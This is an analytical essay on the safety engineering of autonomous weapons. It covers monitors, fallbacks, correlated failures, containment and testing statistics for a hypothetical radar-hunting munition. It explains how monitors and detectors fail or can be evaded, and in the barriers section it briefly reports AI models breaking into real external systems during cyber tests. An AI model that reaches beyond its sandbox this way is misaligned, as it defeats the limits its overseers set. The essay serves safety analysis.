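Engineers also have to choose a threshold. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar objects and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and the radar hunter examines 50 familiar objects on a flight. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A weapon that returned home after any alarm would rarely finish a mission. A better fallback is to skip the flagged object and continue the search, and return only if alarms become much more frequent than in testing.

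Operators will find it hard to check in the field whether the threshold is right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, found that the correct answers needed to measure accuracy are often unavailable during operation. Operators therefore watch for changes in the inputs and outputs instead. A radar-hunting weapon that starts to flag twice as many objects as usual may have a fault, or may have reached an area with more radars.

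Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every mistake, because identifiers also make errors on familiar ones. If an identifier has learned to treat concrete as a sign of a radar, it may mistake a lorry on concrete for a radar without the detector flagging the image as unfamiliar. Attackers can also design inputs to evade such detectors. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting adversarial images.

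### Whether a monitor can check the target

All these calculations start from the state x, which the weapon estimates from its sensors. Engineers can usually bound the error in position and speed and add a margin for it. But no sensor directly measures whether an object is a military radar, so the monitor, like the coded gate, has to rely on a perception component. If that component is wrong, the monitor applies a correct rule to false information.

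Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put a Simplex layer around learned components but acknowledge that sensor noise, distribution shift and uncertainty in perception inevitably carry over into the description of the scene that other software uses. They therefore advise against treating that description as "unquestionable ground truth".

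Suppose the monitor forbids any attack within 200 metres of a person, and uses a learned detector to find people. At dusk the detector misses a person within that distance, so the monitor permits the attack. A mathematical proof of the monitor's code would not have revealed the problem, because the rule and its code are both correct and the error is in the detector.

In Sha's sorting example, the computer can check the output using only the input and output lists, but checking whether an object is a radar is roughly as hard as identifying it. A second identifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but it helps much less if both were trained on similar pictures.

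The most reliable option for engineers may be to have a monitor check the conditions in which the identifier is working. If testing showed that the identifier needs a radar to span at least 40 pixels, the monitor can calculate the span from the camera's height and lens. A 6-metre radar spans 60 pixels when each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, but only 15 from four times that height. If the navigator had learned to fly too high, the monitor would block attacks based on pictures taken from there.

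A different kind of sensor, such as the radar-signal receiver in the modular design, can provide a partly independent check. Zheng and colleagues also recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that other software doesn't treat a guess as a fact. Where possible, planners can have the monitor check an object's location instead of its identity. With a list of protected sites, the monitor can block attacks near a known hospital whatever the identifier's score, but the list doesn't protect a clinic that is missing from it, such as one that opened last week.

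Some parts of the law are even harder to turn into a limit. An attack on a military radar may still be unlawful because of the expected harm to civilians. To check this, the monitor would need an estimate of who is nearby and a judgement about the radar's military value. A coded rule could forbid attacks wherever the weapon detects a civilian, but the rule would depend on the same fallible detection.

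Limits on where and when a weapon operates can indirectly reduce mistaken attacks if people use them to keep the weapon in areas with few civilian objects.

### When aborting is unsafe

An automatic abort ends an attack or a mission without a person's order. For the radar-hunting munition, this usually means turning away and circling, which is fairly safe during the search but harder once the munition dives.

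Suppose a munition dives steeply at 80 metres a second and can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared. With three seconds left, it can still shift its point of impact by about 90 metres (½ × 20 × 3²), but with one second left, by only 10 metres. An abort that late may not move the impact far enough to prevent harm, and an earlier one may send the munition into a house. A safe abort therefore needs an empty spot within reach, which planners or the weapon must choose before the dive. Aircrews already divert some laser-guided bombs by hand, moving the laser to empty ground if they call off an attack.

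A loitering munition that aborts its attack still carries its warhead. Flying home could bring a faulty weapon back to its own troops, and self-destruction scatters fragments. A weapon that lands unexploded may kill someone later unless it deactivates itself. A 1996 international protocol already sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs out, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. These limits do not apply to loitering munitions, but they show how to specify self-deactivation as a measurable requirement.

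Holding fire can also be dangerous when the weapon is defending people. If a missile approaches a ship at 300 metres a second and the defensive gun can open fire at 1,500 metres, the crew has five seconds before impact. A monitor that paused the gun for two seconds over a doubtful reading would use 40 per cent of that time. For such a gun, a coded targeting routine may be a better fallback than holding fire, provided civilian aircraft stay well away.

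Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a virtual fence. If separate monitors handle the two dangers in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the fence. A single monitor that considers both dangers could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For a weapon used near a border, designers have to decide beforehand whether it should crash or cross the border when it cannot avoid both.

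The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not take over during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also stays off if a component it relies on has failed, since a faulty sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

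Designers must also specify what the weapon does when the condition that triggered an abort clears. If the radar hunter aborts when a score falls below the threshold and resumes when it rises again, a score that fluctuates around the threshold could restart the attack several times a second. An abort that stays in force until a person lifts it is safer, but a jammed weapon would then be out of action for the rest of the flight. An enemy who learns what triggers an abort can also cause one.

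People may turn off a monitor that gives false alarms. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the system. Researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the timing. An intervention counts as justified only if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. The system can act this late because it predicts the aircraft's path well. A detector of unfamiliar objects has no comparable deadline, so its designers have to accept more false alarms or more missed errors.

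## Interactions between components, and whether containment reduces the risk

A weapon can have sound modules, working monitors and sensible limits and still do something nobody intended, because its parts affect one another. Engineers call behaviour emergent if it arises from interactions between components and does not appear when any component is tested alone. Emergent behaviour is often useful, as when an aircraft flies although none of its parts can fly alone, but interactions can also cause accidents.

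*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. Engineers had written the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the aircraft fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed the plan, the software had met its specification and no component had failed.

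### How sound parts combine badly

A fix for one module can create a feedback loop with another. In the basic design of the radar hunter, the navigator gets no signal when an identification is uncertain. Suppose the designers send it every score, so that it can circle promising objects and collect more pictures, and the identifier combines the pictures as if each were independent evidence. A water tower scores 0.6, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the odds for six nearly identical pictures gives 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, for a combined score of 0.92, which passes the gate's threshold of 0.9. The high score keeps the navigator circling, which adds pictures and raises the score further. Tests of the identifier on single pictures would never reveal this loop.

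The gate receives only the number 0.92, with no indication that it comes from counting one weak piece of evidence six times. If the munition then broadcasts "radar at this position" to other weapons, the message omits even that number and states a guess as fact.

Delays between modules can also cause errors, even when each module passes its own tests. Suppose the identifier needs 0.3 seconds to score a picture, and another module then calculates the object's location from where the camera is pointing when the score arrives. In straight flight the delay hardly matters. In its tightest turn, however, the aircraft flies at 50 metres a second around a circle with a radius of 150 metres, so it rotates by 0.1 radians during the delay (50 ÷ 150 × 0.3). The calculated location of an object 500 metres away would then be wrong by 50 metres.

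NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 through a similar mismatch. Software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers had started the software early to spread the processor's workload, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

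### Checks that fail together

Designers often respond to such problems by adding a second check. Suppose two checks each miss 5 per cent of errors. If they are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.3, both checks miss 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1.7 per cent of errors, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent expected if the misses were independent. The second check misses about a third of the errors that got past the first, instead of one in 20.

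A single shared cause can produce this correlation. Suppose each check misses 1 per cent of errors in daylight and 41 per cent at dusk, and a tenth of the errors occur at dusk. Each check then misses 5 per cent on average. Even if the checks are independent within each condition, the share of errors that both miss is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², which is again 1.7 per cent. Almost all of these errors occur at dusk. If a commander flew only in daylight, both checks would miss just one error in 10,000.

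Improving the checks helps less when their misses are correlated than when they are independent. Halving both miss rates to 2.5 per cent would cut joint misses by three quarters if the checks were independent, but only by about half, from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent, if the correlation stayed at 0.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 while keeping the miss rates at 5 per cent would do slightly better, lowering joint misses to 0.7 per cent.

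Researchers have measured correlations of about this size between language models, though not between weapon sensors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports an average of about 0.25 for errors in the models' answers. The researchers also trained small classifiers (probes) to read answers from the models' internal states. With one type of probe, greater accuracy reduced the shared error expected from independent mistakes (p₁p₂) from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, but the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent. Two probes disagreed on only about two-fifths of the better one's mistakes.

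Buying the second check from another company may not help much. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found substantial positive correlation between the errors of different models, including models from different families. The correlation could also differ between good and bad cases, so a figure measured on one kind may be wrong for the other. The radar-signal receiver works on a different physical principle from the camera, but the two may still share a clock, power supply and position estimate.

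### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways the operators neither expect nor see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow classed a dam as tightly coupled but simple, a university as complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear power station as both complex and tightly coupled.

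Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre (2016) retells in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its warning light. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

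Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and concludes that better design, testing and training can make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. However, the theory does not give an accident rate, and Scharre accepts that people often cannot predict one, so a buyer cannot use the theory to decide which of two weapons is safer.

Perrow's theory of "normal" accidents can also make a preventable accident look inevitable. In 1991 a Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's timing error grew as its computer ran, and after about 100 hours it had reached a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that this accident was not "normal", although the system was complex and tightly coupled. Specialists knew about the fault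 and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

### Leveson's hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees that interactions cause accidents but thinks that engineers can find and control many of them in advance. Traditional methods estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if the parts are largely independent, behave the same alone as together and do not form feedback loops. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

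1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the whole system that could lead to them.
2. They map who or what sends commands to each part, and what feedback comes back.
3. They work out how each command could be unsafe.
4. They look for the reasons why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

For the radar hunter, the losses might include civilian deaths, and one dangerous state is a dive towards something other than an enemy radar. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the gate's permission to attack.

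| Unsafe command | Example | How it could happen with no broken part |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The gate refuses to permit an attack on a radar that is guiding missiles at friendly aircraft | Jamming has raised the position error above the gate's limit |
| Harmful | The gate permits an attack on a water tower | The navigator and identifier have pushed up the score in a loop |
| Badly timed | The gate permits an attack before the identifier has checked its map of civilian radars | The check takes longer than usual in a crowded area |
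| Wrong duration | The permission stays in force for a 12-second dive while a bus stops beside the radar | Nobody specified when a permission expires |

Each row leads to a requirement. For the last row, designers could make the permission expire after one second unless the gate renews it from a new picture. But a permission that expires late in the dive could cause an unsafe abort, so the analysts would have to examine the new rule too.

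Learned components make the third and fourth steps harder. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpreting for control software trained by trial and reward. Analysts can read the gate's code to see when it permits an attack, but they have to search for the learned navigator's unsafe commands in simulation.

According to Leveson and Thomas, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others did and many more, and took less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so more independent comparisons would be welcome. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Designers can use it to discover that a permission needs an expiry time, but not to determine whether the remaining risk is one in a hundred flights or one in a million.

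### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot's software followed rules that people had programmed, not learned ones. The best public account of the first shooting is the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

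In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to reply to an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had set these criteria broadly to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile in existence.

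The aircraft did not reply to the challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it, possibly because the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew were relying on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and their training stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

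Only the IFF equipment is known to have broken. The computer applied its criteria, the crew followed their rules of engagement, and the Tornado flew at the published speeds and heights. The missing reply was so damaging because it affected two apparently separate safeguards. It helped the computer classify the aircraft as a missile and removed the main evidence that the classification was wrong. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis that applies Leveson's approach, McCarthy (2013) similarly points out that the battery depended on a single source of identification.

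Investigators disagreed about how much of the chain to count as the cause. US Central Command blamed the failed IFF equipment for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin, presenting its findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The difference matters because a force that blames the equipment will repair it but may leave the computer's broad criteria unchanged.

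On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. These matching errors may have had a common source. Scharre gives a different account, in which interference, possibly from nearby radars, produced a false missile track. The operator brought the battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that in its current mode it would then fire automatically. This account leaves it unclear why the missile then hit the F/A-18.

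Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the two aircraft shot down by mistake made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. But the error rate per possible encounter was tiny. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, and estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between them. With two million encounters, an error rate of one in a million would produce two shootings.

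Perrow's theory describes this situation well, but much of what went wrong was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley found that a series of tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct it and operator training did not cover it. These facts support Leveson's view that it is worth searching systematically for dangerous interactions.

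Removing every learned component from a weapon would therefore not prevent accidents of this kind. Learning would make such accidents harder to investigate, though, because a learned classifier has no written criteria to examine. The British inquiry was able to examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad.

### Weapons that react to each other

Separate machines can form a feedback loop even if nobody has connected them. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers were automatically pricing the same textbook. One charged about 1.27 times its rival's price and the other about 0.998 times. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price reached more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

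Suppose two enemy drones patrol a ceasefire line. One switches on its targeting radar whenever an armed aircraft comes within 20 kilometres, and the other attacks any targeting radar pointed at it. Each rule is defensible, but together they start a fight. Neither side can test for this interaction because each keeps its rules secret. Something similar happened between allies in 2003, though a person made the decision to fire. According to Scharre, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar.

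Scharre compares this danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. The causes remain disputed, but trading programs reacting to one another at least made it worse. Stock exchanges now pause trading when prices fall too quickly, but wars have no equivalent authority to pause them. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign website, cites a RAND war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. War games are useful for finding ways a crisis could grow, but not for estimating how likely each one is.

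Weapons on the same side also interact, particularly in a swarm, a group of machines that coordinate through local rules without a central controller. In the past few years, a Hungarian team that includes the physicist Tamás Vicsek has flown 100 autonomous drones at once within a circle of 125 metres' radius, with the drones managing their own traffic. The orderly flow was emergent behaviour that the designers wanted. But the drones were all cooperating, and a swarm at war would also face jamming, decoys and losses. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, so testing two or three together reveals little about how all 100 will behave.

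A swarm can also create false agreement. Suppose the radar hunters attack only when two of them have reported the same object. They all carry the same frozen model, so two of them can make the same mistake, and the second report is not an independent check. A munition can also receive its own report back from another munition and treat it as confirmation. Engineers can prevent this by labelling every report with the munition that made the original observation, but the labels don't prevent mistakes that come from the shared model.

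### The case for containment

Containment limits what a learning component can affect. Inside the weapon, this leaves fewer pathways for an error to travel along. The radar hunter's four main modules could have 12 one-way connections between them, but the basic design needs only five: from the navigator to the other three modules, from the identifier to the gate, and from the gate to the flight controller. The feedback loop with the water tower needed a sixth, from the identifier to the navigator, and cannot form in the same way without it.

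Containment in the outside world limits the damage. Scharre calls the harm a faulty weapon could do before someone corrects it its "damage potential". This depends on the warhead, the ammunition, the range, the speed of attack and the time people need to intervene. Scharre compares several radar-hunting weapons that could share the same faulty seeker. The HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target. Each can hit only one target, whereas an autonomous drone with several missiles could attack wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

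The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) likewise argues that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, area and operating time make the consequences of using it more predictable, but that some unpredictability always remains because the environment triggers the weapon's actions. The evidence supports this modest claim. For example, planners can know that a munition with fuel for 20 minutes cannot attack anything after an hour, even if they cannot foresee every interaction.

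### The case against relying on it

Barriers can themselves cause accidents. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, all the software problems came from the code that managed the two versions.

This objection is much stronger for active barriers than for passive ones. A monitor has sensors, code and a fallback, any of which can interact badly with the rest of the weapon. A smaller fuel tank or a single warhead adds almost nothing that can go wrong.

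Barriers can also fail when the assumptions behind them are wrong. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had flood walls about 30 feet high, but the 2011 tsunami was over 40 feet and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. A virtual fence around a search area is more fragile than a wall because it depends on the weapon's own position estimate. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift that estimate by two kilometres, the fence shifts with it and the monitor detects no violation. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) makes the same point about mathematical certificates, which cover only the properties in the specification and only under its assumptions. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected what was supposed to be a simulation to the internet.

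Some interactions bypass the barriers inside the computer. The navigator determines what the camera captures, even if there is no connection from the identifier to the navigator. If the navigator has learned to fly too high, the identifier will receive poor pictures, and no memory partition can prevent this.

Finally, a barrier may encourage people to take more risks. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as drivers without them, and drove more aggressively. The effect might be smaller in armed forces, which plan and review missions formally. In the earlier example near a town, a limit of one attack cut the average number of wrong attacks per mission from 2.7 to 0.7. If commanders flew four times as many missions because of the limit, the average total would be about 2.7 again, though they would have a chance to stop after the first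 mistake.

A safety feature can also make new missions possible. Scharre points out that nobody can send a Harpy on patrol, because it does not come back and launching one amounts to a decision to use force. A drone that can hold fire and return home could patrol a border during a crisis. The ability to return makes each flight safer, but it also lets militaries send an armed autonomous weapon where a mistake could start a war.

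### Fewer failures and smaller failures

Much of the disagreement about containment comes from treating risk as one quantity. Scharre separates the probability of a failure from its consequences, and containment measures affect the two differently.

| Measure | Probability of a wrong attack | Damage if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A second, different sensor | Lower, but less so if the errors are correlated | Unchanged |
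| Separate memory for each module | Lower, if the cause is a fault spreading inside the computer | Unchanged |
| A smaller search area | Usually lower, because the weapon meets fewer objects | Often lower, because less is within reach |
| One warhead per weapon | Unchanged for the first attack | Limited to one attack |
| Launching in small groups | Unchanged for the first group | Lower, if people learn of the mistake in time to stop |

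The distinction matters most for large numbers of identical weapons. Suppose a force launches 100 munitions, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target. On average one will, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has found a trick that fools the munitions' shared model and makes all 100 attack wrong targets. The average is still one mistake per operation, but if any mistakes happen, all 100 happen in the same operation. Tests that measure only the average error rate would not reveal the difference between the two cases.

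Launching ten munitions at a time and checking the results would limit the damage from the trick to ten wrong attacks, even if nobody had foreseen the trick. The strongest argument for containment is that it limits the consequences of a failure even when people have misjudged its probability, whereas another sensor or a better monitor helps only with the failures it can detect.

Limits on the number of attacks do not cap every kind of harm. Even a limit of one attack would allow a munition to strike a radar that gives a nuclear power early warning of missiles, and that country may take the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Planners therefore have to keep the weapon out of range of such targets.

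## What testing can show

Containment limits the damage when people have misjudged how likely a failure is. They estimate that likelihood through testing, which also uncovers faults that developers can fix. Testing is much better at finding faults than at showing that few remain.

### From data checks to an opposing force

Testers usually start with cheap, artificial tests and work towards expensive, realistic ones. Before running the radar hunter's identifier, they can check its data for wrong labels and missing conditions. If the operating envelope covers four seasons, three times of day, five kinds of terrain and four kinds of camouflage, there are 240 combinations, and a count shows which have no pictures. However, testers can check only for conditions they have thought of. A data check can also catch leakage, in which nearly identical pictures, such as frames from one video, end up in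 both the training set and the test set. Testers can prevent this by putting all the pictures from one site in the same set. Shaya's radar-image network lost accuracy in new scenes, and a random split of the pictures would have hidden most of that loss.

Component tests run each module alone. For the coded gate, testers can work out the right answer in advance and try values just inside and just outside each limit. For the identifier, they need correctly labelled pictures and should report results separately for each condition. The navigator is harder to test because no single route is correct. Engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle, and Grosvenor and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator lists the lack of one among the ways AI can go wrong.

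Some developers also measure neural coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. Zheng and colleagues regard coverage, accuracy and variety of inputs as limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. Tests that show the identifier one picture at a time could activate all its units without revealing the feedback loop that raised the water tower's score.

A simulation could reveal that loop, because it runs all the software together in an artificial world. Engineers can repeat a mission thousands of times, change one detail at a time and crash the aircraft without losing a real one. However, the artificial world contains only what somebody put into it.

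In hardware tests, engineers feed simulated sensor signals to the weapon's real computer. This exposes problems with timing, memory and heat that would not appear on a fast office computer. It also shows whether the compressed model on the weapon's chip behaves like the one the developers trained. Even a small difference in the scores between the two models can make the gate's threshold wrong.

Field trials add real weather, vibration, dust and radio noise. They are expensive, especially if each one destroys a munition, and test ranges often differ from the places where the weapon would be used. A desert range, for example, has few lorries, water towers or people that a munition could attack by mistake, so the absence of such errors there is weak evidence that it would avoid them elsewhere.

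In trials against an opposing force, people play the enemy and try to defeat the weapon. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes US Marines who spent several days helping to train a DARPA system to detect people, and then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system missed them all. Such trials expose weaknesses quickly, but they can't measure how often the weapon would fail in a war, because the result depends on how inventive the players are and what the rules allow. A real enemy may also have months to prepare and a captured munition to study.

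### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon completes a series of trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the limit is:

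p ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The limit means that if the weapon's true failure rate were above 1 per cent, 300 trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because that chance also depends on what people knew before the trials.

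A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the 1 per cent limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.995³⁰⁰). One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and testers would need about 474 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring that bound down to 1 per cent. If they fix the fault, they can't count the earlier trials, because those tested a different version of the weapon.

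The same arithmetic makes civilian machines hard to test. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. For a munition that costs $50,000 and is destroyed in each trial, 30,000 trials would cost $1.5 billion.

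### Trials that resemble one another

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. In practice, testers often fly many missions at each site because moving people and equipment is slow. If the identifier works with the site's light, soil and buildings on the first run, it will probably work on the next nine, so those runs add less evidence than the rule assumes.

A standard formula for the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is:

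effective trials = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of trials, m is the number at each site, and ρ is the correlation between the results of trials at the same site. With 30 sites, 10 runs at each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 trials are therefore equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

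More runs at the same sites would hardly help. With 100 runs at each of the 30 sites, the 3,000 trials would be equivalent to about 59 independent ones. If the testers instead made three runs at each of 100 sites, the original 300 trials would be equivalent to 150 independent ones, and the limit would be 2 per cent. One run at each of 300 sites would give 300 independent trials, provided the sites really were different.

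When trials produce no failures, the formula is only a rule of thumb, because the exact limit depends on how failures cluster. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model, gives a limit of about 3.4 per cent for the 30 sites. Trials without failures also can't show how strongly failures are correlated, so testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier tests in which the weapon did fail, or assume a cautious value.

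Trials may also be correlated because they share a crew, a week of good weather or a batch of munitions. A buyer who reads "300 successful trials" should therefore ask how many sites, seasons and crews they included.

### When the conditions or the enemy change

The bound applies to missions that resemble a random sample from the same mix of conditions as the trials. Suppose 9 of 300 clean trials took place at dusk. Those nine support an upper limit of about 28 per cent on the failure rate at dusk (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials). If commanders then fly every mission at dusk, 28 per cent is the relevant limit, even though neither the weapon nor its test record has changed.

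Testers could set a separate target for each condition, but this soon requires an impractical number of trials. Supporting a limit of 1 per cent in each of the 240 combinations of season, time, terrain and camouflage would take 72,000 independent trials. Testers therefore have to assume that the system performs similarly in some combinations, and they need separate evidence for that assumption.

An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. If radar crews learn that the munition performs badly at dusk, they will switch on their radars at dusk. They may also invent a countermeasure that no trial included, and past successes put no upper limit on how effective it could be. The hit rate of the Excalibur artillery shell in Ukraine collapsed within weeks once Russian forces adapted their jamming, so even an accurate early record soon stopped being a guide to later performance.

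Testers should therefore report the conditions under which a result stops being valid, as well as the result itself. A force could repeat a small set of trials every month against the enemy's latest decoys and jamming, and stop using the weapon in any condition where the results worsen. Thirty such trials can show at best that the failure rate is probably below 10 per cent, but they would quickly reveal a fall in performance like Excalibur's.

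### Simulation and deliberate search

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A computer cluster that runs 1,000 two-hour missions at once would finish 30,000 in 60 hours. Baras and colleagues use such trials to estimate failure rates for the parts of a robot that are too complicated for mathematical proof. They acknowledge that testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults and that trustworthy simulations and field experiments are scarce. Their method first uses calculations that need little computing power to reject designs that clearly fall short, then concentrates the available tests where those calculations are least informative.

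Engineers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose one mission in 100 takes place at dusk among vehicles under netting, and the weapon fails in 1 per cent of those missions and in no others. Random simulation would produce an average of one failure in every 10,000 runs, while simulating only those dusk missions would produce one in every 100. Engineers can then multiply the measured rate by the 1 per cent share of such missions to get the overall failure rate.

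Search software can find such conditions automatically. It changes the weather, the decoys or the positions of vehicles, keeps the changes that bring the weapon closer to a failure, and repeats the process. Researchers used one such method, adaptive stress testing, to look for near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. In 2023, a University of Michigan team reported that training simulated drivers to create dangerous situations made tests of self-driving cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

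These gains don't remove the need for broad testing. In the dusk example, the calculation is correct only if the weapon does not fail in the other 99 per cent of missions, and supporting a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000 for those missions would still take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A search may also find no failures because it covered the wrong conditions. Zheng and colleagues suggest deriving scenarios from a formal description of the required behaviour and feeding each failure back into that description. They would use large AI models to help write the tests, with independent checks on the results.

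#### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can misrepresent some conditions and omit others. Its images may be too clean, or its aircraft may respond too quickly. A simplified aircraft model, for example, led the X-62A to exceed its g limit by small amounts. A learned navigation system may also pick up behaviors that work only because of an error in the simulated physics.

Simulated successes provide no evidence about conditions the simulator omits. Suppose the radar hunter completes 30,000 simulated missions without a failure, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate in the simulated world. If one real mission in 100 involves something the simulator lacks, such as a new type of decoy, the weapon might fail on every such mission. The limit on its overall failure rate is then about 1 per cent, roughly what 300 independent field trials without a failure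 would have supported.

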